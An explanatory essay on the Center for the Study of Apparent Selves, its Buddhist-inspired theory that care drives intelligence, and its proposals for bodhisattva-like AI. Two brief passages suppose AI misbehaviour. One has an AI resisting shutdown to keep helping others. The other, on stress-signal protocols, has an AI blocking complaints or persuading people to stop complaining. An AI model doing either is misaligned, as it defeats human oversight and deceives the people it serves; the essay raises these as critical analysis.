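# The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves and its care-based account of intelligence and AI

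## What is the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves, and who works there?

The Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS) is a small research group in Kathmandu, Nepal. Its members use Buddhist philosophy, biology and computer science to study what intelligence is and what kind of artificial intelligence (AI) people should build. The director is Thomas Doctor, a scholar and translator of Tibetan Buddhist texts. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), the group's best-known work, argues that the range of what an agent can care about largely determines how intelligent it is. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues published the paper in the journal *Entropy*.

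The Rangjung Yeshe Institute, a Buddhist college in Kathmandu, hosts the centre. In its announcement, *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*, the institute gave the centre the task of explaining what Buddhism and AI can learn from each other. The institute also houses Kathmandu University's Centre for Buddhist Studies, which is inside a large working monastery and combines traditional Himalayan learning with modern academic study. Most members of the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves hold their main posts in Japan, Canada and the United States, so in practice it is an international network.

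### The name and the Buddhist terms

The name comes from the Buddhist doctrine of no-self, which holds that selves appear to exist but that no single, lasting, controlling self does. Buddhists accept that people experience themselves as someone in particular, but deny that anything permanent and indivisible lies behind the experience. A traditional illustration compares a person with a chariot, which is nothing more than its wheels, axle and body in the right arrangement. In the language of cognitive science, Doctor and colleagues describe a self as a model that a perceiving system constructs, and they say the system uses the same machinery to model itself and others.

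They also argue against the "controlling" part. To choose a thought before having it, a person would have to know what it was, and so would already have thought it. Otherwise some earlier act of control would have to select the thought, and another act before that one, without end. They conclude that control over single thoughts is incoherent, but that years of practice may give people slow control over the kinds of thought they tend to have. Someone could accept this argument and still believe in a lasting self, so the case against permanence has to rest on other grounds, such as the chariot comparison.

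Buddhist writers have traditionally argued from no-self that selfish action is pointless, since there is no enduring individual who must win out, and that concern can therefore spread to others. This raises the question of who benefits from care if there are no real individuals. Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that this is a perennial issue in Buddhist philosophy and hope their account of selves will contribute to the debate.

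The bodhisattva embodies the moral. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, the broad tradition that includes Tibetan Buddhism, a bodhisattva is an agent who has accepted responsibility for the flourishing of all sentient beings. The path begins with the bodhisattva vow, a commitment to reach awakening for their benefit. Awakening here includes omniscience, meaning knowledge of all things both as they are and as they appear. The vow therefore ties a moral aim to a cognitive one, which is why a group interested in intelligence has built so much on it.

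A bodhisattva tries to relieve *duḥkha*, a Sanskrit term usually translated as "suffering". The group prefers "stress", by which it means the gap between an agent's current state and the state it is driven towards. A bacterium short of sugar has such a gap, and arguably so does a thermostat in a cold room, though few people would say that a thermostat suffers. The term "stress" lets the group discuss monks and bacteria in the same vocabulary, but describing a system as under stress leaves open whether it feels anything.

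Doctor and colleagues deliberately redefine "care", "stress" and "self". They describe their method as "deep integration", in which no discipline's vocabulary takes priority and shared terms acquire their meaning from the encounter between fields. They therefore supply a glossary, which readers need because it is easy to slip back into the everyday senses of these words halfway through an argument.

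### The people

Doctor has studied Buddhist philosophy at Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling Monastery in Kathmandu since the late 1980s and has a doctorate in Buddhist studies from the University of Lausanne, according to Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium*. His translations include a Tibetan commentary on the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*, the founding treatise of the Madhyamaka school, whose philosophers extend the denial of a fixed essence from persons to everything else. He is now principal of the institute and professor of Buddhist studies there. He is also AI Strategic Consultant at 84000, a project translating the Tibetan Buddhist canon into English, according to its profile *Thomas H. Doctor*. His job there is to bring ideas from the canon into discussions of AI alignment, safety and ethics.

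Olaf Witkowski, a co-founder of the centre and its AI lead scientist, has a background in artificial life. Researchers in this field build systems with lifelike properties, using software, robots or chemicals, to study the forms life could take as well as those it has taken on Earth. They typically start with simple agents that follow simple rules, let them vary, compete and reproduce, and look for behaviour that nobody programmed.

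Witkowski is president of the International Society for Artificial Life and the founding director of Cross Labs, a Kyoto research institute that studies the principles of intelligence and the abstract characteristics of lifelike systems. The syllabus for its 2025 summer school gives two algorithms as examples of artificial life's influence on machine learning. NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies evolves both the wiring of a neural network and the strengths of its connections. MAP-Elites keeps the best solution of each of many kinds, while an ordinary optimiser keeps only one solution. Both came out of an interest in diversity, which is also a theme of the centre's papers.

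Olaf Witkowski studies information flows in living systems and collective intelligence, according to his profile at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he was a visitor. This background suits a group that denies fixed selves, because an agent in an artificial-life model is often a pattern that arises from interactions among parts, and the modeller can watch it form, merge with others or dissolve. It also lets the group state its ideas in computational terms. The 2022 paper, for instance, compares stress to a loss function, which measures how far a learning system's output is from the output its designers want.

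Elizaveta Solomonova works in the Neurophilosophy Lab at McGill University in Montreal and studies dreams, sleep, memory and meditation, particularly states where waking and dreaming blur. In a dream, the brain constructs a self and a world, so dreams are a natural case to study for anyone who thinks that selves are constructions. Bill Duane, who directs strategy and implementation, spent nine years as an engineering executive at Google, where he led the teams that ran the infrastructure for web search and later for Gmail and related products. He then spent five years on wellbeing programmes for Google's staff.

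These four made up the research team in 2020. The institute's symposium programme, which dates from 2024 or later, lists two more members. Iman Gurung qualified in medicine at Peking University, took a doctorate in electrophysiology at Cambridge and now advises politicians and businesses in Nepal. Paul Colognese, who trained as a mathematician, is an independent AI alignment researcher. He works on a theory of agents and their goals, aiming to detect and control the goals of AI systems. He is the only member whose biography gives alignment as his main subject.

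Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche, abbot of Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling and founder of the institute, sits on the centre's advisory board. "Rinpoche" is a title of respect for Tibetan teachers.

Michael Levin seems to have started as an outside collaborator and later become a member in name, while his chair and laboratory remain at Tufts University in Massachusetts. He is a developmental biologist whose laboratory studies the decisions that living systems make at every level, from molecular pathways and cells to populations. He was not on the team that the institute introduced in 2020, and the 2022 paper, for which he was the corresponding author, lists him under Tufts and Harvard's Wyss Institute rather than the centre. The later symposium programme lists him as the centre's lead for developmental biology and regenerative medicine and includes him in a roundtable of its members. His experiments are not the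 centre's own work, but because he is a co-author of its theory, they are not independent support for it either.

### Diverse intelligence and alignment

Levin and the centre are both interested in diverse intelligence, the study of intelligence in any kind of system, including cells, animals, machines and hybrids of these. Researchers in this area look for a measure of intelligence that does not depend on brains or ancestry. Doctor and colleagues use competence at reaching a goal when circumstances change.

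Their examples show why they want such a measure. Xenobots are tiny organisms that biologists assemble from frog skin cells. They develop and behave in coherent ways, although natural selection did not shape them for the form they have. An observer who meets a new kind of fish can expect roughly fish-like behaviour, but has no such guide for a xenobot or a robot controlled by living brain tissue. Doctor and colleagues think that Buddhists are well prepared for this situation, because they direct their concern at "all sentient beings" and have never tied it to a fixed list of species. This is a good point about the scope of concern, but it does not help to decide which of the new systems are sentient.

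The group approaches AI mainly through the problem of alignment, which is how to make an AI system pursue the aims and values it should. In *Building Bodhisattvas*, an essay he wrote for Buddhistdoor Global ahead of a conference in Taipei in June 2024, Doctor objected to a common version of the problem, in which the system's goals should match human values. He argued that humanity has no coherent set of values to match. Individuals struggle to say consistently what they want, whole societies struggle more, and people have an uneven record of caring for one another and for the environment. He therefore proposed the bodhisattva as a better model for advanced AI than people as they are.

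Doctor is right that "human values" is too vague a target. But the bodhisattva ideal is also a choice of values, and a demanding one, since it counts the welfare of every sentient being. People who now disagree about what humans owe to farm animals would disagree about this ideal too. Doctor holds that the ideal extends beyond Buddhism because it rests on universal principles of compassion and knowledge. He does not fully answer whether people outside the tradition would accept it as a standard for machines.

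### Funding and output

The centre's funding has come from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which supports research on what it calls "big questions". The foundation has made three grants for projects directed by Doctor. The first (number 0470) was $233,496 for work from March 2020 to August 2022. The project description, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*, proposed a "translational handbook" that would pair key Buddhist concepts with practical AI issues such as moral decisions and unexpected consequences, which the team would then test through workshops and publications.

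One early product was a two-evening public webinar in November 2020 on what the absence of essence implies for cognitive science and AI. The main scholarly result of these years was the *Entropy* paper, which came out in May 2022, shortly before the grant ended. It presents a theory of intelligence with a glossary attached, which makes it more ambitious than a handbook but less practical. It does not work through particular moral decisions that an engineer might need to program.

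The second grant (number 30684) provided $100,000 for a workshop project from August 2022 to August 2023. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as the Driver of Intelligence*, specialists in biology, psychology, medicine, Buddhism and computing would meet in Nepal to describe, criticise and model "caring intelligences", and the team would produce models, videos, stories and reports. The group's 2023 paper on the stress-care-intelligence loop, a conceptual model of any agent, is the closest match for the promised modelling.

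A 2022 workshop in Nepal, very likely the one that this grant paid for, also led to *Insights*, a collection of short essays. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), Announcement of First Publication* describes the collection as a collaboration with Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche, available in English and Tibetan and open to further contributions. (The *Entropy* paper is older, so "first publication" presumably means the first under the centre's own name.) The essays explain scientific findings to religious leaders, on topics including artificial minds and the merging of technology with biology. *Insights* is the nearest thing to the handbook of the first grant, which was meant to bring Buddhist ideas to AI, but the essays mostly bring science to Buddhists and other believers.

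The third grant ran from July 2023 to June 2024 and went to the centre itself, whereas the earlier two had gone to the institute's foundation. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence*, the group planned to advance the development of an AI agent with the characteristics of a bodhisattva, and a final meeting in the Himalayas was expected to lead to a collected volume or a special journal issue.

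The grant's phrase "advance the development" is vague enough that conceptual work can count towards it, and conceptual work is what the group had produced as the grant drew to a close. In his 2024 essay, Doctor called his reflections preliminary and presented bodhisattva-like intelligence as something still to be understood and built. It is easier to point to a product for the grant's other aim, reaching a broad audience through storytelling. After a workshop at Namo Buddha in Nepal, the Templeton World Charity Foundation released a video, *Humans or AI* (2024), in which Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche said that a kind intelligence helps everyone, whether it is human or artificial, and warned that greedy use of AI could widen the gap between rich and poor.

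Signs of activity since then are fewer and come mostly from individual members. In 2025 Levin gave a conference talk, *The Biology of Apparent Selves*, on bioengineered systems as models for studying contemplation. A later preprint, *Selves as Perspectives*, returns to the same themes. It treats intelligent agents as perspectives that differ only in the objects they perceive, and its subtitle includes the phrase "a Bodhisattva Project".

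## How does the 2022 paper argue that care drives intelligence?

Doctor and colleagues define both care and intelligence in terms of stress, the gap that an agent is driven to close. Care is concern for relieving stress, the agent's own or another's, and intelligence is the degree to which an agent can identify stress and seek its relief. Care shows in the effort an agent makes, so an observer can look for it even in a bacterium.

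These terms describe a feedback loop that biologists call homeostasis. A system measures its state, compares the result with a setpoint, acts to reduce the difference and measures again. The difference keeps the loop running, so on this account stress drives all goal-directed behaviour. Doctor and colleagues think the loop is easy to extend. An agent that senses its own state needs only to add sensors that face outwards, and another agent's stress can then drive its behaviour too. They hold that taking on others' stress as a main goal "necessarily" widens an agent's range of concern and raises its intelligence.

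Whether this is right depends partly on how one reads the definition of intelligence. The capacity to identify stress and seek relief is weaker than the capacity to provide relief. A nurse in a village without medicine may be very good at recognising illness but unable to cure it. Elsewhere in the paper, intelligence means competence at reaching goals, or skill in navigating a "problem space", the set of states a system could move through while solving a problem. Both of these definitions include some measure of success. The argument from care is easiest to make with the weaker definition, but its conclusions about superintelligence require one that includes success.

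### The cognitive light cone

The group compares the concerns of very different agents using a diagram that Levin introduced in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019). One axis stands for time and the other compresses the three dimensions of space. The agent sits at the centre, and an outline around it marks the most distant events that it can measure and tries to regulate. Levin called this outline a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams in relativity theory that show which events a flash of light could reach.

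A bacterium has a tiny cone because it manages the sugar concentration around it with a little memory and prediction. A dog remembers a good deal and cares about a larger area, but it probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work towards goals beyond their own deaths. Levin saw no upper limit, and in 2019 he had already asked whether "Buddha-hood" might be a cone large enough for direct concern with the welfare of a vast number of beings.

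The diagram gives the group a rough version of the brain-independent measure it wants. Levin called the diagram semi-quantitative and said it needed much more work before people who study animals or AI could apply it directly.

The meaning of the outline changed between the two papers. In 2019 it enclosed what a system can measure, model and try to affect, so it depended on the system's abilities. In 2022 Doctor and colleagues described it as the limit of an agent's possible goals, as distinct from what the agent can sense and affect. They therefore drew two cones. The physical light cone contains the states an agent can reach from where it is now, and the care light cone contains the states it cares about, whether or not it can reach them.

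They illustrate the split with chess, where each state is a position on the board. The physical cone holds every position that the rules allow from the present one, and the care cone might hold positions that contain a checkmate. A player who has lost the queen and both rooks may still hope for a ladder mate, in which two of those pieces drive the king to the edge of the board. Unless a pawn could still promote, that position is in the care cone but not the physical one. A win may also be possible but too many moves ahead for the player to see, which puts it in the physical cone but not the care cone. A perfect player who saw every possibility would have a care cone covering every possible board.

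The chess example shows why one cone is not enough, but "care" has two senses in it. The player who hopes for a ladder mate cares in the ordinary sense of wanting something. For the distant win and the perfect player, the edge of the care cone depends on how far ahead someone can calculate, which is a skill. The bodhisattva vow is a resolution, but nobody becomes a perfect player by resolving to consider every move.

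### Why connected cells cooperate

The biological part of the argument explains how an agent's concern could grow without anyone deciding to expand it. Cells often signal by secreting chemicals, which receptors on other cells detect, so the message arrives from outside. Gap junctions are channels that join the interiors of neighbouring cells and let signals pass directly between them. If an injury causes a spike of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to its neighbours. Nothing about the calcium marks which cell was injured, so each cell has the same information it would have if the injury were its own.

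Doctor and colleagues argue that this strongly favours cooperation. A connected cell cannot hide information from its neighbours, and if it harms them, the effects reach it within seconds. Levin had stressed in 2019 that cells in a body are as selfish as free-living ones but defend a bigger self. That self also has bigger goals. A lone cell works towards becoming two cells, while a connected group can build a hand with the right number of fingers, a target that no single cell can represent.

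Cancer is the reverse. When its gap junctions shut down, a cell loses the signals that bound it to the body and goes back to behaving like a single-celled organism. It multiplies as much as it can and treats the rest of the body as an environment to exploit. Levin describes this as a self that shrinks in time as well as space, since healthy tissue maintains a body for decades, while a tumour may kill its host and itself within a year. He cites experiments in which researchers turned normal pigment cells metastatic in genetically normal tadpoles by changing the voltage of a particular group of cells. In other experiments, shifting cells' voltage the opposite way stopped human cancer genes from producing tumours.

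These experiments are good evidence that electrical signals between cells help prevent cancer. The idea that selves grow and shrink is an interpretation of the experiments. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin himself offers the account of gap junctions as a hypothesis about how evolution binds many small selves into a larger one.

Even if the hypothesis is right, connected cells differ from a person who takes a vow. Levin explains there that cells that join a network can sense and act at a greater distance, and that they gain memory and predictive power. Their abilities grow along with their goals, while a vow adds only goals. The cells also cooperate because they lose track of which cell each signal came from, whereas a bodhisattva has to know who has each need in order to meet it.

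### From the vow to intelligence

Doctor and colleagues present the bodhisattva vow as a deliberate expansion of the care cone. They imagine someone whose care cone is already vast but still finite, perhaps a person who has explored distant galaxies with a view to space travel many generations from now. Taking the vow makes the cone infinite, because the vow covers all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. The cone also extends into the past, since helping people skilfully requires some knowledge of how their situation arose.

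The group concedes that the person who leaves the ceremony will notice no such change and will live much as before. Their diagram therefore shows a new bodhisattva with an ordinary human physical cone inside an unlimited field of care. The central step in the argument is that "according to the light cone schema, care translates into intelligence", so unlimited care establishes a link to unlimited intelligence. The group finds the same idea in Buddhist tradition, which describes this first expression of universal care as "the root of omniscience".

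Step by step, the argument is:

1. The larger an agent's light cone, the more intelligent the agent.
2. The edge of the cone is the edge of what the agent can care about.
3. The vow removes that edge.
4. So the vow opens the way to unlimited intelligence.

The argument needs steps 1 and 3 to be true of the same cone, but each is plausible for a different one. Step 1 is plausible for Levin's original cone, which encloses what an agent can measure and try to affect, and step 3 for the care cone, because people can commit themselves to things far beyond their reach.

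### Does wider care bring more ability?

An agent can be concerned with more stress than it can relieve. As a made-up example, suppose your room is 3 degrees too cold and your neighbour's is 8 degrees too cold. A heating controller that counts only your room registers a stress of 3, while one that counts both rooms registers 11. Suppose also that the heater can add only 3 degrees in total, however the controller divides them. Either controller then relieves 3 degrees of stress, which leaves 0 for the first and 8 for the second.

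The wider controller can identify stress that it used to miss and send heat to the colder room. That may count as an improvement on the weak definition of intelligence. But the improvement depends on having a thermometer next door, which a commitment to the neighbour's comfort does not provide.

Levin's later work separates scope from ability more clearly. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe a light cone with many dimensions, including an agent's "radius of care" and the variety of ways it can reach its goals. They still see feedback between care and intelligence, but say the dimensions "do not necessarily co-vary". A honey bee, for instance, can navigate over a large area while its goals extend only a short way in time.

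Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define the cone by the largest goal that a system can reliably achieve, which makes it a measure of capacity. They also propose a formula for intelligence:

K = log₁₀ (expected cost of random search ÷ expected cost of the agent's search)

If random moves would use 1,000 units of energy to reach a goal and the agent uses 10, then K is 2. The modelled cases were an amoeba that follows a chemical signal and a flatworm that regrows its head in a barium solution. The savings ranged from two-hundredfold to sextillionfold, or a K of roughly 2.3 to 21. An agent's preferences determine what counts as a goal, but K depends on how much less energy the agent uses to reach it than random moves would. Extending the agent's concern to every sentient being creates a much harder problem but does not by itself make the agent better at solving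 it.

The best reply is that care drives intelligence over time. A controller has a reason to find a bigger heater while it is still 8 degrees from its target, but not once it has reached it. The vow includes this motive, since the bodhisattva promises to acquire the knowledge needed to help everyone. Doctor and colleagues describe a cycle in which a wider cone requires more intelligence, and greater intelligence reveals more problems. They accept that this cycle never ends in peace, so they think a bodhisattva must take the vow gladly.

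Whether wider concern makes agents more capable is an empirical question. The group allows that the cycle can break down. Unmet need can exhaust people as well as motivate them, and an agent that cannot learn or obtain resources will not become more capable, however much it cares. Other pressures also build capacity, and Pezzulo and Levin give a large role to evolutionary arms races, in which organisms have to improve because their neighbours have become faster or stronger. They add that it is sometimes intelligent to narrow one's scope. Greater capacity might also lead to care. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) explores whether agents that maximise "empowerment", roughly their influence over their surroundings, could come to model other agents and care for them.

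Researchers could test the reply by giving agents the same starting abilities and different scopes of concern, then seeing which agents learn more. The 2022 paper reports no experiments. Its section on "approaching a mathematical representation" of the light cones contains no equations. Doctor and colleagues use the section to discuss measures of complexity and compare two ways of calculating pi. They never specify how much intelligence a care cone of a given size should produce, so the diagrams illustrate the central step but don't support it.

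### Can an agent with unlimited care have goals?

The unlimited cone also causes a problem within the model. Doctor and colleagues write that goals cease to exist if the care cone shrinks to a point or spreads over the whole space of possible states. The first case is plain, since an agent that cares about nothing has no goals. The second makes sense if the cone contains the states that an agent wants, because a thermostat that accepted every temperature would never switch on. But the bodhisattva's care cone fills the whole space, so by this rule the bodhisattva should have no goals, although the vow is meant to supply the largest goal there is.

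They answer that the finite physical cone remains. A new bodhisattva is still a human being who can reach only some states from here, and without that limit the diagram would show "pure perfection". The limit explains why the bodhisattva still has work to do, but not why the bodhisattva prefers one outcome to another, because a limit on what an agent can reach does not make any state better than the rest. For example, the thermostat that accepts every temperature would still have no goal if its heater were weaker.

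The account would be better if it separated the states an agent evaluates from the states it wants. A bodhisattva could then evaluate the condition of every being and still want only those states in which beings flourish. The chess example already depends on this distinction, since the perfect player's care cone covers every board and the player still wants to win. With this change, the group would have to restrict the claim about vanishing goals to agents that rank all states equally. It would also need a more detailed diagram, because the paper's sketches of uneven care cones, such as that of a "historian" who cares mostly about the past, show how much an agent cares about a state but not whether it wants that state to occur.

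### Three rival ambitions

Doctor and colleagues compare the bodhisattva with three other agents whose ambitions also cover all of time and space, one of which wants only to know everything. They argue that care drives an agent both to measure the world and to change it, while the pursuit of knowledge includes no explicit drive to change anything. They suggest that pursuing only knowledge may be so passive that it defeats itself, and they hypothesise that superintelligence requires care. Physics fits this argument poorly, because curiosity about what matter consists of has led people to build enormous particle accelerators, which shows that the pursuit of knowledge can require a great deal of change.

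The paper also considers an agent that vows to subjugate everyone for its own pleasure. The group argues that personal needs are limited and rather predictable, since people mostly want similar things, such as wealth and health, while a bodhisattva has to discover and answer an endless variety of needs. The contrast between the aims is fair, but a simple aim can still require complicated means, as checkmate does in chess. A tyrant who faces resistance has to work out what each opponent knows and plans, which may take as much understanding as helping them would.

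The hardest comparison is with Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who tried to distract the future Buddha on the eve of his awakening. Buddhist texts also treat Māra as an impersonal principle of obstruction, and the group suggests entropy and the finite speed of light as physical counterparts. Māra wants every being to remain unawakened and seeks nothing for himself. His concern thus extends as far as the bodhisattva's, and the group gives him a larger cone than the selfish agents have.

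Both cones are unlimited, so their size cannot distinguish them. Doctor and colleagues instead compare how much work each aim involves. They tentatively propose that Māra wishes only to preserve the status quo, and that this takes far less measurement and modification than endless transformation.

Māra's task is easy with beings who would never have awakened anyway, because he can leave them alone, but it grows with the skill of any bodhisattva at work, because he has to detect and block each attempt at awakening, including attempts by new methods. He is holding a state steady against disturbance, which is homeostasis, the starting point of the group's whole account of intelligence. Levin treats maintaining a body over decades as a far larger goal than anything a single cell pursues, although it also preserves a status quo. Pezzulo and Levin cite the good regulator theorem, which in simple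 terms states that a system capable of adaptive control over its environment must have or embody a model of it. This applies whether the system is obstructing people or helping them.

Māra's task is therefore smaller than the bodhisattva's only if he meets little resistance. If he meets a lot, the model gives no clear reason to rank him lower, and a very wide care cone does not indicate good will. The group could appeal to the Buddhist argument that insight into no-self undermines selfish action, but they describe Māra as having no selfish wishes.

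## What would a caring AI without a fixed self be like?

A year after the *Entropy* paper, the same five researchers published *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (Witkowski, Doctor and colleagues, 2023). It combines stress, care and intelligence in a single model, the stress-care-intelligence (SCI) feedback loop, which is meant to fit living things, machines and mixtures of the two.

The loop starts with stress, when an agent perceives a mismatch between how things are and how they should be. Care is the concern to resolve the mismatch, and it leads the agent to use its intelligence to find out what is wrong and change it. The agent then perceives whatever mismatch remains, and the loop runs again. A gardener who finds her tomato plants wilting wants them to recover, so she checks the soil and waters them. If they are still wilting the next day, she looks for disease.

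The 2022 definition of stress was the gap itself. The new definition is the agent's perception of the gap, so wilting plants cause a gardener no stress until she notices them. This is an improvement, because a gap that an agent cannot detect cannot drive its behaviour. The authors also take the "should be" in the loop as evidence of an intrinsic link between what exists and what is right. But a burglar facing a locked safe perceives a mismatch too, between how things are and how he thinks they should be, so the loop shows that agents have standards but not that those standards are good.

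In his 2024 essay for Buddhistdoor Global, Doctor described how a loop changes over time. A system that seeks out stress grows in intelligence, one that only maintains the status quo stays as it is, and one that avoids stress shrinks. He added that ignoring stress is a way of caring about it. This claim makes the model hard to test, since every response to stress then counts as care. It is also hard to reconcile with the group's earlier view that an agent shows care through the effort it makes, because ignoring a problem may take no effort.

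### Do machines have to produce themselves?

The word "autopoietic" in the paper's title comes from the Greek words for "self" and "bringing forth". The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis in the 1970s to describe how a living system continually produces its own parts. A cell's chemistry, for example, builds the membrane that holds that chemistry in. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than its own parts.

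Witkowski and colleagues begin with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and trace a transition from *poiesis*, bringing something forth, to autopoiesis and then to enactivism, which explains the mind through a living being's activity in its surroundings. They formulate the SCI loop on this basis. Then, in acknowledgement of Maturana and Varela, they consider it in relation to the bodhisattva, a classic Buddhist model for cultivating intelligence.

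*Entangled Autopoiesis*, a 2025 paper on psychotherapy and neuroscience, reports that researchers disagree about whether autopoiesis extends beyond biology. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that Maturana and Varela defined a system's organisation by the relations among its components, without specifying what the components are made of. Their definition therefore does not rule out a computer. But present AI systems do not make their own chips or electricity. Doctor and colleagues noted in 2022 that artificial systems often depend on human maintainers, and suggested that in such cases one might treat the AI and its maintainer as a single system. This preserves the comparison with life, but the system that produces itself then includes people as well as the machine.

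Some researchers tie care to the possibility of dying. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* also starts from Heidegger and sets two conditions for an embodied agent: it must be part of its environment, and it must drift towards a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. A chatbot does not cease to exist if it answers badly. The SCI loop requires much less, since any perceived mismatch will start it, and a system can correct errors without producing itself. The loop therefore covers more machines than autopoiesis does, but unlike autopoiesis, it does not explain why anything should matter to them.

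### Does no-self lead to care?

According to Witkowski and colleagues, SCI loops are individuals only because of their dynamics, so the model needs no permanent essence inside an agent. Doctor and Linkenhoker (2023) draw a lesson for AI from this way of thinking in *What Buddhism Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence*. They note that Buddhists see the sense of being a single, enduring individual as the root of many problems, and suggest rethinking how intelligence grows so that it does not revolve around one enduring focal point.

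An AI that sees nothing special in its own survival may be safer because it has less reason to protect itself at other people's expense. But even a perfectly selfless AI could resist being switched off for the sake of those it wants to help, since it cannot relieve anyone's suffering once it is off.

The group also needs no-self to lead to something positive, which is care for everyone. Doctor and colleagues present the traditional reasoning roughly as follows:

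1. Ordinary agents take themselves to be the subject of their experiences and the controller of their actions, and so to deserve special care.
2. Analysis shows that agent, object and action depend on one another. They are neither separate things nor the same thing, and none has a reality of its own.
3. After this insight the world of selves appears again, but the agent's own self no longer seems special.
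4. The agent then cares for all apparent individuals as naturally as it used to care for itself.

Step 2 is easy to accept for roles, since there is no rescuer without someone to rescue and an act of rescuing. But a woman who never rescues anyone still exists, so the step depends on the broader Madhyamaka claim that nothing about her is independent of other things.

The larger gap is between steps 3 and 4. An agent that gives its own stress a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0 could become impartial either by raising the others to 1 or by lowering its own to 0 and caring about nobody. Śāntideva, the eighth-century Indian author of *The Way of the Bodhisattva*, which the group cites, reasoned that suffering has no real owner, so one should prevent either all of it or none. He took it for granted that nobody would choose none. Paul Williams, in a 1998 book that the group also cites,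 objected that pain makes no sense without someone who is in pain.

The group can answer Williams by saying that pain belongs to apparent selves, which return in step 3. To answer the worry about indifference, it has to appeal to the order of the bodhisattva path, on which the bodhisattva first takes the vow, out of loving care, and then gradually cultivates insight. On this reading, care comes from the commitment, and no-self removes the favouritism. This position is coherent, but it gives no-self a smaller part than the slogan "intelligence as care" suggests. A developer who somehow gave a machine insight into no-self and nothing else would have no reason to expect it to care.

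Doctor's 2024 essay also applies the doctrine to stress, which he connects with mistaken perceptions of fixed identity. He thinks a system that understood emptiness, the dependence of everything on other things, could face endless problems without being overwhelmed. But if stress rests on a mistake, correcting the mistake might also remove the motive to act. Doctor seems to think the system would lose its own distress while still recognising everyone else's, which again requires its care to come from something other than its understanding of emptiness.

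### Commitment in place of control

An AI without a controlling self still has to behave reliably. Doctor and colleagues argue that nobody can choose a thought before having it, so they rely on practices that slowly shift the statistical distribution of a person's thoughts. The bodhisattva vow is one such practice, and they call it a method of control for agents who understand that no enduring controller exists.

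The argument works against perfect control, its stated target, but people have useful control over periods much shorter than a lifetime of practice. Someone can decide to multiply 17 by 23 without already thinking "391". The argument does not apply here because the decision determines what kind of thought will follow, but not its content.

The idea of shifting a distribution suits machine learning, because training a language model changes the probabilities of its possible outputs without anyone choosing each sentence in advance. But a person who takes a vow is trying to change their own tendencies, while a developer is trying to change those of another system, so training is more like bringing up a child. This raises the question of whether the system has adopted the commitment or only learned to act as if it had.

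### Passing stress from one system to another

Doctor and colleagues think engineers already build something like stress into machines. One example is the loss function of a system that learns from photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat". In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, they equate negative reward with stress. Training reduces the stress in both cases.

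The group then describes how stress could move between systems. One system signals its stress, and a second responds in a way that reduces it. This requires a protocol, a shared way of turning stress into signals and signals into helpful action. People who give instructions to an AI already pass some of their stress to it, and an AI that reports errors passes some back. The group proposes such protocols as a foundation for artificial "Bodhisattva agents".

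Levin describes a biological version in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*. Cells across the body use the same stress molecules, so a stressed cell's signal closely mimics its neighbours' own stress signals. This makes the signal unpleasant for them and gives them a reason to help. In Levin's account, stress binds many small agents into one larger feedback loop. Shreesha and Levin (2024), listed on the Levin Lab's *Preprints* page, use a computational model to study how stress coordinates morphogenesis, the process by which a body takes shape.

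An unpleasant signal does not guarantee help, however. A baby's cry bothers its parents, who can end their own discomfort by feeding the baby or by closing the door. An AI that aims to reduce the stress signals it receives could block them or persuade people to stop complaining. To prevent this, its reward would have to depend on how people are actually doing, which is much harder to measure than what they signal. Senders also have a reason to exaggerate, because whoever exaggerates most gets the most help. This is often a problem among people with different interests, whereas cells in one body have little to gain from exaggerating.

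A protocol also helps only those who can use it. A fish cannot give written feedback, and nobody yet knows what distress would look like in a xenobot, if it has any. Doctor and colleagues therefore treat giving AI the ability to recognise and relate to sentient beings as a key design challenge, along with developing the tools people need to do the same.

### A partner with moral standing

Because stress passes in both directions, Witkowski and colleagues see technology as a partner in a relationship with humans rather than a mere tool. They say neither side should be subservient to the other, and integration and mutual respect should be the default. The 2022 paper mentioned hybrid chess, in which people and chess programs play as a team and may do better than either would alone.

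Chess shows that integrating with a machine can be useful, but a reason to respect the machine has to depend on something about the machine itself. People integrate so closely with their glasses that they forget they are wearing them, yet they have no obligations to the glasses.

Doctor and colleagues suggest assessing a being's moral standing by how much care it can show for others, now or as a latent potential. They imagine that someone's spouse receives an artificial kidney, then several artificial organs, then an artificial replacement for part of the brain and finally for all of it, with every function preserved. The kidney surely makes no moral difference, and no later operation is an obvious place to draw a line. They conclude that moral standing cannot depend on what a being is made of or how it came to exist. They also reject performance on intelligence tests as a basis for moral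 standing.

The thought experiment is a good argument against judging by material or origin, but it doesn't favor care over other criteria. The spouse also keeps their memories and, if preserving function is enough, their capacity to feel pain. Judging by pain would sometimes give a different result. A sea turtle that buries its eggs and leaves shows little care for others, yet most people would think it wrong to torture it. Appealing to "latent potential" would include a newborn baby but not the turtle. The test of care also conflicts with the bodhisattva ideal of caring for all sentient beings, including selfish ones.

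The other half of the group's suggestion, that care is a guide to the kind of relationship people can have with another being, is more plausible. Doctor and Linkenhoker come closer to the usual view of moral standing when they ask whether it would be defensible to develop an AI that can feel pain or loneliness.

### From loops to perspectives

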